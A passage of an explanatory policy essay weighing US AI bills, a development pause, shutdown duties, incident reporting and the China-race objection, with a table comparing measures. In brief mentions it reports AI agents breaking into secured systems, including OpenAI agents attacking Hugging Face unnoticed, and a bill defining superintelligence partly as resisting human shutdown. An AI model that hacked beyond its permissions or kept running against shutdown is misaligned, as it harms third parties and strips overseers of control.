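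Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go further in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation and to keep running when a human tries to shut it down. AI agents have already broken into secured systems, and METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The bill's scope therefore depends heavily on whether a system would have to meet every criterion or only some.

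Any of these bills would need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto it. Democrats also disagree over whether to create a special committee on AI, partly because existing committees would lose influence to it.

### Which measures would help undo or trace harm?

Someone who mainly worries about harm that nobody can repair or explain should support some of these proposals more than others, because some would make mistakes easier to correct while leaving AI's pace almost unchanged, and others would mainly delay the next model. The table also includes staged release, in which a company gives a new model to a few customers first and widens access if nothing goes wrong.

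| Measure | Easier to undo? | Easier to trace? | Slower development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Yes, while the company keeps the weights | Somewhat, with fewer users to check | Delays release more than research |
| Duty to maintain a shutdown ability | Stops harm in progress but repairs nothing | No | Hardly |
| Compulsory incident reporting | Indirectly, through earlier warning | Yes | Hardly |
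| Independent audits | Indirectly, by finding faults early | Yes, if auditors check the records | Somewhat |
| Liability for agents' hacking | Pays victims for losses | Gives companies a reason to keep records | Perhaps |
| Pause on advanced models | Not by itself | No | Yes |
| Local limits on data centres | No | No | A little, unless builders go elsewhere |

If AIPI's question about an off switch is a fair guide, a shutdown duty is the most popular of these measures, but it would not stop downloaded copies of open-weight models. It also works only if someone knows there is something to stop, and OpenAI at first did not know this when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Reporting and shutdown duties are therefore more useful together than separately.

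A pause can make harm more reversible only if people use the time well. Phil Aroneanu, Irreplaceable's executive director, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. If Congress used a year to require incident reports and better security, the models released afterwards would be safer to use, but without such changes the same models would arrive a year later with the same weaknesses. A pause on new models would also do nothing about agents that people have already connected to their files and bank accounts.

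### The case against slowing down

Trump's main objection is that China would get ahead. If American companies stopped and Chinese companies did not, the most capable AI would still be built before long, but a rival government would control it. The United States would have given up the economic benefits and its influence over how safely people use the technology. This is a strong objection to the United States stopping alone, particularly for people who mainly fear misuse.

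Most people take the rivalry with China seriously but do not accept Trump's conclusion. El Balad reports that 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought it important to keep competing with China in AI, but 81% put safety ahead of staying in front. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she could not see the logic of "Well, they're doing it, so we have to do it".

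Stewart's reply is fair as a moral complaint but does not address the danger that a rival might misuse its lead. A better reply is that the objection applies to only some of the measures. An incident report or a working off switch takes a company little time, so China's progress is a poor reason to go without them. Both sides could also slow down. After reading that China might carry on without restrictions, 55% of respondents in AIPI's survey supported working with other countries on shared safety standards and 26% opposed it.

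The American government has not always put the race with China first. Lau and colleagues report that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by then. Supporters could say such sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers. Still, it is hard to argue that the United States cannot spare a few months for safety checks when it is also offering China the hardware to catch up.

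How much winning the AI race matters depends on the danger. Building powerful AI first may help if the worst risk is a hostile government that has it, but the builder's nationality makes little difference if the worst risk is a system that nobody can control. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who compares the attempt to build superintelligence to Russian roulette, is clearly worried about the second danger.

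The other main objection, which Sunstein raised about precaution in general, is that delay harms people too. Ben McAdams, who won a House seat in Utah with support from Leading the Future, said that AI "could potentially cure cancer, but it could also destroy our kids".

Supporters of a pause can reply that researchers could keep using existing models, since the proposals aim at more powerful ones. This would reduce the loss from a pause but not eliminate it, because some discoveries may need better models. The loss and the danger are equally uncertain in size, so people who demand firm evidence for either should demand it for both.
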